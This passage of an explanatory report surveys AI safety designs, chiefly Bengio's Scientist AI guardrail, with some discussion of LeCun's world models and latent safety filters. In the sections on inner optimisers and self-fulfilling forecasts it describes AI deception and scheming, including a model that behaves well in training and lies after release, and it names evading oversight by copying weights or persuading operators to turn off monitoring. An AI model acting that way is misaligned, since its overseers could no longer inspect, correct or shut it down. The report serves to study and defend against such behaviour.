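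Other researchers are working on the predictions and the search. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, cites recent studies of hierarchical planning, sparser representations, and world models that adapt while the agent plans. However, Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May showed current models remain brittle.

### Safety costs in reinforcement learning

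Researchers in safe control have been putting separate safety costs into learning systems for some time. After each action in *SafeDreamer* (2023), the environment returns a reward for progress and a cost for breaking a safety rule. The system learns a world model and trains one critic for the reward and another for the cost. It then trains its policy on sequences of events simulated by the world model, where mistakes do no real damage.

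SafeDreamer combines the two numbers with a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight on the safety cost that changes during training. In the usual form of this method, designers set a limit on the total cost, and the weight rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. For the hospital robot, this would replace the fixed weight w on near passes. The designers would decide how many near passes to tolerate in a day instead of how many seconds of delay one near pass is worth. A safety officer could discuss a daily limit much more easily. But any limit above zero still permits some near passes.

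The method also needs a source for the safety cost. A simulator can supply it because its programmers know where every object is, but in a real corridor nothing automatically assigns a number when the robot frightens someone. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) similarly trains a driving policy with a world model that generates future scenes and explicit estimates of their safety, so it also needs examples that already include a safety cost.

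### Teaching a robot what a spill looks like

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) studies a robot arm that has to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. Spilling is hard to write as a formula, because the formula would have to describe the soft bag, the gripper, the table and every loose sweet, and the robot can't see the sweets inside the bag.

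The team used examples instead. They recorded 1,300 runs with the arm. In 1,000 it moved randomly, in 150 it lifted the bag without a spill, and in 150 it spilled sweets on the table. People then labelled the images that showed a failure. From these labels the researchers trained a classifier, ℓ, which is the system's only definition of "unsafe". It takes the world model's representation of a scene and returns a number, which training pushes above zero for safe scenes and below zero for failures.

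Recognising a spill is not enough to prevent one, because once the arm has jerked the bag upwards it may be too late to save the sweets. The system therefore also learns a value, V, for each state z:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max V(z′) }

Here z′ is the state the world model predicts after the robot's next action, and the maximum is over all available actions. V is the lowest safety score the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can from now on. If V is below zero, the robot will fail whatever it does. Computing V exactly is intractable for representations this large, so the researchers approximate it by reinforcement learning inside the world model.

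The *latent safety filter* checks actions proposed by the person or policy controlling the arm. It predicts the state each action would lead to. If V is well above zero there, the action goes ahead, and otherwise a safety policy takes over. Scientist AI's guardrail would also check actions proposed by something else, but this filter replaces the ones it rejects as well as blocking them.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, a problem for which they could calculate the right answer. The filter succeeded for 240 of the 250 starting positions from which the car could stay safe. A version with access to the car's true position succeeded for 246.

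In a harder simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. The researchers ran each method from 50 starting arrangements. SQRL, the comparison method in the table, estimates the risk of a violation and intervenes when that risk passes a threshold.

| Method | Lifted safely | Knocked over a red block | Neither |
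|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty during training, no filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The first row shows the same problem as the hospital robot in the previous section. The policy was penalised for knocking over red blocks, but it learned to lift the green block even when that meant knocking one over. The researchers acknowledge that more work on the weights might have helped. SQRL shows how sensitive results can be to a threshold, since halving it prevented a few more accidents but left the task unfinished in 70 per cent of runs.

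For the test with a real bag of Skittles, the researchers deliberately trained a poor policy. It copied people who lifted the bag by its closed end, which was harmless in the demonstrations because the opening was sealed. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 73.4 per cent of its 15 runs. The filter reduced that to 26.4 per cent, or four runs, three of which spilled a single Skittle. The filter didn't interfere with a good policy, which spilled one Skittle with it and one without.

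The filter still worked when the team changed the colour of the Skittles bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed with bags of Classic and Peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer and more papery. The researchers attribute this to the world model, which had never learned how the new bags move, even though the image network recognised them as similar. If they are right, the filter failed because the robot couldn't predict when a spill was coming, even though it had a good definition of one.

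Nakamura and colleagues say that the world model needs some unsafe data, since the filter can protect only against outcomes that the model can predict. Collecting that data does little harm when the accident is spilling a few sweets on a table, but a hospital can't stage 150 collisions with patients. They also say that their implementation has no formal safety guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong.

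Penalising spilled sweets and toppled blocks extends safety costs beyond collisions, but these are still physical events visible in an image. None of these experiments penalises deception. To train a similar classifier for the hospital robot, people would have to label situations in which a nurse had been misled, and the robot would need to represent what she believed about the insulin. The classifier is separate from the policy it supervises, and engineers can freeze and test it, but it learns its definition of failure from labelled examples rather than from a rule someone wrote.

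### AMI Labs

AMI Labs, where LeCun now pursues this programme, was less than three months old when it raised its $1.03 billion. The deal valued the company at $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The investors include Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office.

On its home page, *Real World. Real Intelligence*, AMI Labs says it wants its systems to remember, reason and plan, and to be "controllable and safe". In a March 2026 statement, reposted in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026), the company describes planning subject to safety guardrails. A hospital would need much more detail, starting with which predicted states the guardrails penalise and whether a task can outweigh them.

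AMI's intended uses include industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare, according to a profile by F4 Fund. It has no product yet. *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), ClawBeat's summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that Michael Rabbat, who co-wrote the V-JEPA 2 paper and is now AMI's vice-president of world models, told a conference in September 2026 that the company was in a "research and building phase". He did not discuss product plans. The only timetable in circulation is secondhand, from the encyclopedia entry *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs*, which says the company isn't expected to have anything to sell for around five years.

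## How is Scientist AI meant to predict without having goals?

LeCun's planners need a cost function because they choose actions. Bengio wants to start from a system that estimates what is true and what is likely to happen, but doesn't choose actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) models this system on an idealised scientist and gives it two parts. A world model, of a broader kind than LeCun's, generates theories that would explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts work with probabilities, so the system can report how uncertain its answers are.

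The team proposed that Scientist AI could help human scientists by suggesting hypotheses and experiments. It could also act as a guardrail by checking what AI agents are about to do. Finally, it could help researchers build superintelligent AI, which the team considers especially dangerous to attempt using agents.

The proposal depends on separating prediction from preference. A weather model can forecast a storm without preferring any particular weather. Similarly, a system might predict that a nurse will lie about a missed dose, or that another AI will resist being switched off, without having any plan of its own.

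*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio and colleagues, July 2026) develops the idea into a formal design with three stages. First, software rewrites the training data. The Predictor then learns to estimate probabilities from the rewritten data, and ordinary program code determines which of its answers to release.

### Who said it, and is it true?

Pretraining teaches a language model to reproduce common falsehoods along with facts. Scientist AI's training data would be rewritten to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", a process Bengio and colleagues call *epistemic contextualization*. Each record becomes either a *factual observation* or a *communication act*. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computer program, or a proven statement. A communication act records what a particular source said, where, and when. Most text becomes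 a communication act.

Suppose Marc, a pharmacy assistant, types into the ward log that the insulin has left the pharmacy. There are two ways to write this down:

- Communication act: *Marc wrote in the ward log at 14:12 on 3 March, "The insulin left the pharmacy at 14:10."*
- Factual statement: *The insulin left the pharmacy at 14:10 on 3 March.*

Only the communication act goes into the training data as something that happened. The factual statement is a hypothesis, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability. Say that other records make it 80 per cent likely that the insulin has left. Marc makes this log entry 90 per cent of the time when the insulin has left, but also 20 per cent of the time when it hasn't, because he sometimes fills in the log early. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

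P(left | log entry) = (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.95

Suppose the scanner on the pharmacy door, which misses one tray in twenty, has recorded no tray leaving. That is a measurement, so it goes into the data as a factual observation, and the probability falls to about 0.47. It is still true that Marc wrote the entry. A language model trained on the same log would learn to imitate Marc's entries, including his premature reassurances.

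In Bengio and colleagues' example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society's website claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards, and the Predictor would presumably give the claim itself almost no probability. A remark that isn't a factual claim, such as "Red is the best color", becomes a record of who said it. An instruction to ignore previous instructions would likewise become a record that somebody wrote those words. The team expects this to give the system some protection against manipulation but hasn't shown how much.

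However, the team provides only requirements for the rewriting step, not a completed algorithm. Some statements will be difficult to sort. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement. The formal paper treats scientific theories that people communicate as communication acts, although the designers may give some scientific statements factual status and would have to decide which ones. The mathematics assumes that everything recorded as an observation is true, so a false claim filed as a fact would have a probability of 1, and no later evidence could lower it. Bengio and colleagues suggest data-quality checks to catch such mistakes.

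### Probabilities and hidden facts

The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that results from updating on all the data:

Pₙ(·) = P₀(·| Dₙ)

P₀ is the *prior*, the probabilities before any data. It covers possible causal models of the world and would favour those with shorter descriptions. Dₙ is the dataset of n rewritten records. The training objective must reach its minimum, zero, only when the Predictor gives the same probability as Pₙ for every question. Such answers can still be wrong, but Bengio and colleagues call them honest because they depend on the prior and the data, not on what would follow from giving them.

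Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly, so the Predictor is a neural network that approximates it. According to the 2025 proposal, Scientist AI would become both safer and more accurate with more computing power, because it would get closer to the one correct solution. But computation cannot replace missing records. If the hospital has never recorded what happens when two drugs are combined, even the exact posterior may underestimate the danger.

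The Predictor can answer a question directly, or it can use a second network, the *Explainer*, to propose hidden facts that would account for the data. The Predictor then estimates how likely each one is and what would follow from it. Bengio and colleagues compare the two routes to fast and slow thinking, as LeCun does with his two modes, but their slow route searches for explanations rather than for actions, as LeCun's does.

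Suppose someone asks whether the insulin will reach the ward by 14:30. The Explainer proposes the hidden fact that it left the pharmacy at 14:10, which has a probability of 0.47. If the insulin did leave, it has a 90 per cent chance of arriving in time, and if it didn't, a 20 per cent chance. The answer is the weighted average:

0.47 × 0.9 + 0.53 × 0.2 ≈ 0.53

If the Predictor's direct answer were 0.8, the two routes would conflict, and training penalises such inconsistencies. Training also exposes explanations that merely sound good, because the probabilities of the stated reasons have to support the conclusion.

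Whenever a record says that someone claimed X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. Without this rule, the Predictor would get little training in predicting whether facts are true, because most of the data will be communication acts. The team expects facts to become the main explanations because a single fact can explain many records. For example, the fact that the insulin left would explain Marc's entry, the gap on the pharmacy shelf, and a nurse's thank-you message.

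This is plausible, but Bengio and colleagues present it as an assumption to test. In subjects with few direct measurements, the Predictor might learn something closer to "most experts would accept X" than "X is true". The two usually agree, so the data would seldom reveal the difference. The proposed tests include asking the same question in both forms and checking whether answers stay the same when the question is paraphrased or translated.

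In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether existing language models give consistent answers by the two routes. He gave seven models short sets of records, such as the track records of several news sources, and asked for the direct probability and its components in separate conversations. The two most consistent models were GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, whose direct answers differed from the probabilities calculated from their components by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were substantially inconsistent and remained so when he reworded the questions. In every model, larger inconsistencies tended to go with larger errors, so a mismatch is a useful warning of error.

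These results make consistency a weak test of Scientist AI, since the best models are already nearly consistent without the new training. A system can also be consistent but wrong. For example, if the Predictor gave Marc's word too much weight, its direct answer and its calculation could match exactly and both be wrong about whether the insulin had left the pharmacy.

### Training without a stake in the outcome

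A predictor could be accurate and still cause harm if training gave it a reason to influence what it predicts. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to make sure he is right. A forecasting system could do something similar whenever people act on its forecasts.

Suppose the Predictor publishes the chance that a ward will run out of masks this week. If it publishes 90 per cent, the nurses stockpile masks and the ward runs out, but if it publishes 10 per cent, they don't stockpile and there are enough. If developers keep the version of the Predictor with the most accurate forecasts after release, they might select one that causes shortages, because forecasting a shortage helps make the forecast come true.

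*Consequence-invariant training* is meant to keep the Predictor from developing goals. The training objective, the weight updates and the choice of which version to keep must not favour a Predictor because of what its answers bring about. This rules out reinforcement learning from human feedback. It also rules out well-meant rewards, such as favouring versions whose answers make a hospital safer, because the team wants the Predictor to have no preferences about the future, even good ones.

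The Predictor may still learn from training to forecast the effects of actions, including the effects of publishing its own answers. If the hospital records a mask shortage, that record can go into the dataset for a later Predictor, but it cannot change the training of the current one.

The mask forecast also has two self-consistent answers, since 90 per cent and 10 per cent would each turn out about right if published. In symbols, a published forecast q should satisfy

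q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

Here Q is the Predictor, y is the shortage, and x is the background information. The "do" term means that the system publishes q as its forecast. There may be several solutions or none. If there are several, Bengio and colleagues would have ordinary program code choose one by written criteria, such as the lowest predicted harm. The choice still affects whether the ward runs out of masks, but people can read and dispute the rule used to make it.

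The formal definition of consequence-invariance uses symmetry. Suppose we relabel possible futures in a way that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike.

For example, a marker might move one step left or right along a line at each moment, in a direction affected by the published forecast. Left and right are mirror images, and a Predictor with this symmetry must do the opposite at −3 of what it does at +3. It cannot steer the marker to +5 from both places, because it would have to push right at both. The team points out that the Predictor could still steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image.

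The hospital has far fewer exact mirror images than the line, so it is unclear how much this symmetry would protect it. The team requires the training process to be symmetric but doesn't require this of every Predictor, since a partly trained one will make lopsided errors. The team concedes that even the symmetry of the training process is hard to check from outside. The ban on rewarding consequences is easier to audit because engineers can inspect the training code, but exactly how it relates to the formal definition is still an open question.

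### The safety bound

Even without a reward for causing harm, training might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The paper's central theorem limits the probability of this:

νₜ{Q : Q is dangerous} ≤ C_bad × R_shell

At any training step t, the probability that the process has produced a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad times R_shell. A Predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers, with the guardrail in place, would raise the probability of a specified harm by more than an acceptable amount, compared with releasing no answers.

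Suppose we sorted a vast collection of untrained Predictors with random weights into bands by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. Some fraction of each band would be dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions. Training may make dangerous Predictors more common within a band, and C_bad is the largest factor by which it can multiply their fraction.

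If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If C_bad is a billion, the bound is 1, which is no help because every probability is at most 1.

The proof takes only a few lines. In every band, the dangerous share after training is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the same limit holds for the average across bands. Showing that C_bad and R_shell are both small is harder, and for this the team relies on assumptions and informal arguments.

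The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor supervising a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical replies to each, so the Predictor would have to approve 10,000 harmful replies. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

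The team calls these figures illustrative and notes that the theorem does not assume independence. But the fraction is so tiny because the figures do assume it, which is unrealistic for a neural network that applies what it has learned to many related questions. Suppose the Predictor has mistakenly learned that users who stop complaining are recovering. That one rule could lead it to approve all 10,000 replies, and it might be no rarer than many other mistaken rules. The team recognises that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, but expects it to conflict with other evidence and raise the loss. That is reasonable if the data include enough people who stopped complaining and got worse.

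The team argues that C_bad should be small because consequence-invariant training gives no direct signal towards dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour them if danger happened to correlate with something it does reward, such as accuracy, but the team assumes that any such correlation is weak.

Researchers can't calculate either number directly in practice, but they could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. Random sampling is also unlikely to help with the most important bands, because a network with random weights will almost never be as accurate as a trained one.

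The paper also includes a weaker result that doesn't depend on the assumption about C_bad. With unlimited computation, the Predictor approaches the exact posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the guardrail. This still assumes that the posterior behind the guardrail would be safe enough over a whole deployment.

### What the argument leaves out

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the formal paper with the claim that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The argument itself covers only the danger that the Predictor develops a hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues say that it does not cover:

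- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power
- people who use the Predictor's answers to do harm
- the safety of agents built on the Predictor, or of several Predictors interacting
- manipulated questions, or a prior or dataset that someone has designed to steer the answers
- whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards

The argument leaves out ordinary prediction errors, which matter for the hospital. A Predictor trained on too few evacuations may underestimate the risk of a crowded corridor, and a patient can be injured as a result even though the Predictor has no hidden goal. The argument also works best for harms that require many wrong answers, because coordinated errors are rare. It offers much less protection against a single mistaken answer that helps someone make a poison.

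### Could prediction produce an agent anyway?

A network may have to do something like planning to predict a chess grandmaster's next move. Some researchers worry that training could produce an *inner optimiser*, a process inside the network that pursues its own objective. Such a process might predict accurately during training and misreport risks later, when a false answer would advance that objective.

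Bengio and colleagues reply that an inner optimiser could cause serious harm only through a coordinated pattern of wrong answers. The wrong answers would raise the loss, and training would not reward the pattern for its effects. They also require a minimum share of the training questions to be about safety, and they give the Predictor no memory between questions.

That makes hidden scheming harder, but the loss is an average over training questions, so an inner optimiser that could tell training from use could have a low loss and lie only after release. In a paper on LawZero's research page, Fornasiere and colleagues masked the internal activity of ordinary language models at one sentence, or added noise to it, and the models could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use such masking during training, so the researchers suggest that a model might be able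 to detect that it is being trained. If the Predictor could do this too, its behaviour in training would be weaker evidence of its behaviour in use.

Another objection is that the Predictor may have learned things that its outputs don't reveal. Researchers use the term *eliciting latent knowledge* for the problem of getting a system to report what it has learned instead of what people would say or like to hear. Scientist AI is meant to help by describing hidden facts in the same language as observed ones, so that people can ask about the hidden facts directly. The Explainer also has to state its reasons, and the Predictor has to give each one a probability.

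Bengio and colleagues accept that this is only a partial solution, because some of what the network has learned may be impossible to put into words. A summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* describes a system that may withhold knowledge but "won't lie". Withheld knowledge can still be a serious problem for a guardrail. If the network has picked up a faint pattern that precedes falls but cannot express it, the hospital may get an estimate that looks honest but omits that pattern.

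### From predictor to agent

People want AI systems that do things, so even if the Predictor has no goals, someone will probably build an agent around it. Bengio and colleagues accept this and would put the agent's goals in separate program code that people can inspect. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio said he wants to turn the Predictor into an agent himself, after first building a guardrail. He would do this by asking it how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal.

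This brings Bengio's proposal much closer to LeCun's. Both systems would choose actions based on their predicted results, and people would state the goal separately. Instrumental convergence then becomes a worry again, even if the system making the predictions has no goals. Bengio told Wiblin that similar mathematics could provide safety guarantees for the agent, but the July paper leaves agents to future work.

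A critique on LessWrong, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, argues that Scientist AI would have the same kinds of alignment failure as agents, and that the method falls short in theory and practice. It also questions the idea of an AI that can predict the world but not model itself. The 2025 proposal suggested predicting what would happen in an imagined world where the AI doesn't exist or has no effect. The formal paper reduces this difficulty by having the Predictor forecast the effects of its own published answers.

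### LawZero's progress

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). By the time of Wiblin's interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million. Training a Scientist AI on the scale of the leading language models would cost billions, and Wiblin reports that critics worry it could arrive too late to matter. Bengio replied that the stakes justify trying several approaches, even without a guarantee that this one will work.

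LawZero plans to train small Predictors from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same data. It also plans to fine-tune existing open models to behave more like Scientist AI. Fine-tuning would be quicker, but the mathematical guarantees wouldn't apply, because the models would already have learned to imitate people. Bengio also distrusts the effects of fine-tuning, though LawZero would use it with a different objective.

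In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and test the main components at scale. LawZero's research page lists the theoretical papers and the study of masked activity in language models, but no results from a trained Predictor.

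## How does the Scientist AI guardrail decide what to block, and who defines harm?

Scientist AI has a guardrail because a Predictor without goals can still give an answer that gets someone hurt. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues set out how the guardrail's code uses the Predictor's own forecasts of a specified harm to compare the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it.

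### Two forecasts and a threshold

The code compares the two risks as *log-odds*. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), and its log-odds, written logit(p), are the natural logarithm of that number. A probability of 50 per cent has log-odds of 0, and smaller probabilities have negative log-odds. The rule is

rise = max{0, logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | abstain)}

withhold if rise ≥ α

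where H is the harmful event and α is a threshold that the designers choose.

The same rule can check an action if the designers name a safe default in place of silence. Suppose the hospital robot proposes to drive down the east corridor, the default is to wait at the pharmacy, and H is an injury to anyone in the next ten minutes. The Predictor estimates the risk at 2 per cent if the robot goes and 1 per cent if it waits. The log-odds are −3.892 and −4.595, so going raises them by about 0.70. The code blocks the trip if α is 0.5 but allows it if α is 1.

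A rise of 0.5 in log-odds means that the odds have grown by a factor of about 1.65, whatever they were to begin with. This has some odd effects:

| Risk if the robot waits | Risk if it goes | Extra injuries per 10,000 trips | Rise in log-odds | Result with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 1 | 0.69 | Blocked |
| 1% | 2% | 100 | 0.70 | Blocked |
| 50% | 60% | 1,000 | 0.41 | Allowed |

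The rule is strict about rare harms and lenient where the danger is already high. That suits catastrophes, since doubling even a tiny chance of disaster is serious, but it works less well in a hospital, where the trip the rule allows would injure far more people than either trip it blocks.

Log-odds are infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1, so the designers also set a floor and a ceiling on the probabilities. If the floor were 0.1 per cent, both risks in the first row would count as 0.1 per cent, the rise would be zero, and the robot would go. A floor set too high would therefore disable the guardrail for the rare harms it otherwise handles most strictly.

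The threshold α also applies to one release at a time. Ten answers that each raise the log-odds by 0.4 would all pass a threshold of 0.5, but if the rises added up, an initial risk of 0.1 per cent would grow to about 5 per cent. Bengio and colleagues set a second limit on the total risk that a deployment may add. They suggest dividing that limit among individual releases but leave the details to future work.

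### When waiting is the danger

Now suppose the patient needs the insulin urgently, and H covers any serious harm to a patient, including harm from a late dose. The risk is 10 per cent if the robot waits and 2 per cent if it drives carefully. Driving lowers the log-odds of harm, so the rise counts as zero and the robot goes, as it should.

If the designers had defined H as a collision, the risks would still be 1 per cent for waiting and 2 per cent for going. The guardrail would work as designed and block the trip, and the patient would go without insulin.

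Even with the broader definition, a dangerous default makes the rule too permissive. Suppose the robot proposes to race through a crowd, with a total risk of 9 per cent. The code allows this because the default, waiting, has a risk of 10 per cent, although careful driving would be much safer. If the default were to call a porter, with a risk of 3 per cent, racing would raise the log-odds by 1.16 and the code would block it, while still allowing careful driving.

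Bengio and colleagues' framework assumes that withholding is the conservative choice. They acknowledge that situations where withholding carries its own risk need a separate analysis, which they don't provide. They also say that for agents, somebody has to supply a conservative default action. In a hospital, finding that action may take most of the effort, since doing nothing is often wrong for a sick person.

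### The most cautious plausible theory

The Predictor's estimate is roughly an average over all the theories that might explain the data, weighted by how plausible each one is, so it can be low even when one theory predicts serious harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows who. If that person is in the minority, a vote may approve a dangerous action. Listening only to the most alarmed member would be safe, but that member's theory may be much less plausible than the others.

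Their first method multiplies each theory's plausibility by the risk it predicts, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's risk as the estimate. Suppose the corridor floor is wet and there are three theories about the robot:

| Theory | Plausibility | Predicted risk of injury | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wheels grip normally | 0.70 | 1% | 0.007 |
| The robot skids at corners | 0.25 | 4% | 0.010 |
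| The robot can't stop for a pedestrian | 0.05 | 50% | 0.025 |

The average risk is 4.2 per cent, but the cautious estimate is 50 per cent because the third theory has the largest product. If further tests cut the third theory's plausibility to 0.01 and raised the first's to 0.74, the second theory would have the largest product and the cautious estimate would fall to 4 per cent.

With enough data, this estimate is never below the true risk, because the true theory eventually becomes the most plausible one. Any theory that predicts less harm than the true theory is then no more plausible, so its product of plausibility and risk is smaller. The method picks the theory with the largest product, so it never picks a theory that predicts less harm than the true one.

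The proof requires the true theory to be among the candidates, with a prior probability above zero. It also requires each observation to be an independent draw from the same unchanging source, which is unrealistic for a robot whose route today affects what it observes tomorrow. The proof doesn't specify how much data is enough.

A second method does not require independence. It ranks the theories from most to least plausible and keeps each one whose plausibility is at least a fraction β of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. The estimate is the highest risk that any kept theory predicts. With β at 0.1, the method keeps the first two theories in the table and the estimate is 4 per cent. With β at 0.04, it keeps all three and the estimate is 50 per cent.

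This method also guarantees that if β is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate never falls below the true risk. The designers don't know which theory is true, so they don't know its prior probability either. They would have to guess it, and a safe guess means a very small β.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tried both methods on a toy problem, a slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent. A hidden pattern determines which features produce rewards, and the agent learns about it from the rewards it receives. But if a single reward exceeds a certain level, the machine explodes and the game ends. The design imitates cases where what the user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

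Each game lasted at most 25 turns, and the researchers ran 10,000 games with each guardrail. They compared the two cautious methods with a guardrail that used the average risk and with a "cheating" guardrail that knew the true pattern. Every guardrail blocked actions whose estimated risk was above a cutoff.

Even though every risk estimate was correct, the cheating guardrail's safety depended on the cutoff. Almost no games ended in an explosion with a low cutoff, but many did with a cutoff of 10 per cent. An agent that took a 10 per cent risk on each of 25 turns would have about a 93 per cent chance of an explosion.

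When β was close to zero, the second cautious method blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. When β was close to one, it blocked very little and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like the average-risk guardrail, sometimes doing worse on both explosions and reward and sometimes better on both. The first method was about as cautious as the second was at a low β.

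This is weak support for cautious bounds as a practical guardrail. There were 1,024 possible patterns, all equally likely at the start, so a 95 per cent guarantee would need a β below about 0.00005, and at values that low the agent can hardly act. When β was large, the method usually underestimated the risk where it mattered most, for actions with a true 50 per cent chance of an explosion. It overestimated the risk mainly for less dangerous actions.

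Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem because even a large dataset may not rule out a simple theory under which a harmless action counts as harmful. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour. The 2026 guardrail is closer to the averaging method and relies on a conservative α to allow for errors in the estimate.

### Harm as an input

All these calculations assume that H has already been defined. The proof of the safety theorem in the 2026 paper doesn't depend on which event H is, so the theorem would hold equally for a harmless event. A hospital's managers could set H to "the hospital receives bad publicity", and the guardrail might then block a truthful warning to a patient.

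Bengio and colleagues write that choosing H is a normative decision that people should make, and that they do not settle whether designers have chosen well. They say that finding a definition that could withstand optimisation pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem", but that H need not be perfect for their purposes because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. (It also affects which safety questions the training has to cover.) This is a fair reply to the worry that a flawed H would give the Predictor a bad goal, but the guardrail is the part of the system meant to prevent harm, and it would not protect a patient whose injury falls outside the definition.

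They offer two general examples of H. One is escape from human oversight, where the system has meaningfully reduced people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, for example by copying its weights to an outside server or persuading operators to turn off monitoring. The other is a concentration of economic, computational or political resources in a single actor beyond a specified threshold. Designers must still decide what counts as a meaningful reduction and where to put the threshold.

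In these examples, deception is only a way to cause harm. If the robot falsely tells a nurse that the insulin has left the pharmacy, and the delay hurts nobody, neither definition covers the lie. A designer who objects to the lie itself would have to include the nurse's false belief in H.

H can be a sentence in ordinary language, and the Predictor can assign probabilities to several readings of it. Suppose H is "the robot harms a patient", and there is a 10 per cent chance that "harm" includes frightening someone. The risk of injury is 1 per cent whether or not the robot goes, but if fright counts, the risk of harm from going is 20 per cent. The overall risk of going is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9 per cent. Compared with 1 per cent, that is a rise of 1.08 in log-odds, enough to block the trip at a threshold of 0.5. Even an unlikely reading can make the guardrail more cautious, but only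 if the Predictor gives it some probability.

The Predictor also needs evidence about when harm occurs. The 2024 method requires such data, but Bengio and colleagues leave collecting them to future work. They also point out that the theories "harm occurred" and "somebody recorded harm" fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate. If the robot injured a patient off camera, the injury would count as harm only under the first theory. With a small enough β, the cautious method probably keeps both theories. If the true theory treats tampering with the records as harmful, the system could then avoid tampering even before any had occurred.

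### "A said that torture is wrong"

Moral claims raise a further difficulty because people disagree about whether they can be true at all. Non-cognitivist philosophers hold that "torture is wrong" expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false. Bengio and colleagues avoid taking sides by storing the claim as a communication act, such as "A said that torture is wrong", which is true or false whatever one thinks about morality.

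The stored record is neutral, but what the system does next seems less so. The Explainer has to consider whether a factual claim is true, but it doesn't have to do this for a preference. The designers would have to decide whether to treat "torture is wrong" as a factual claim or a preference, and that looks very much like taking a side.

Bengio and colleagues say that even if moral claims are true or false, Scientist AI, like human scientists, is not guaranteed to converge on moral truth. Their argument for accuracy covers only claims with a determinate truth value.

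The Predictor could still be useful in a moral argument. It could estimate how many nurses would object to a reassuring lie, how often such lies delay treatment, or whether patients who learn of them stop trusting the staff. People would have to decide whether the lie counts as harm if most nurses approve of it, and whether the patients' opinion should matter more than the nurses'. They would then set H and the thresholds accordingly.

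### Harm compared with what?

A general definition of harm might spare designers from listing harms one at a time. Philosophers have struggled to find one. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes Bradley, who called the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble". Computer scientists have nevertheless proposed formal definitions based on causal models, which are sets of equations describing how each variable depends on others.

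*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Both treatments have a survival rate of 80 per cent, but only treatment 2 kills patients who would have lived without treatment.

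Their definition compares what happened to a person with what would have happened to the same person under a default action:

harm = expected value of max{0, U(default) − U(actual)}

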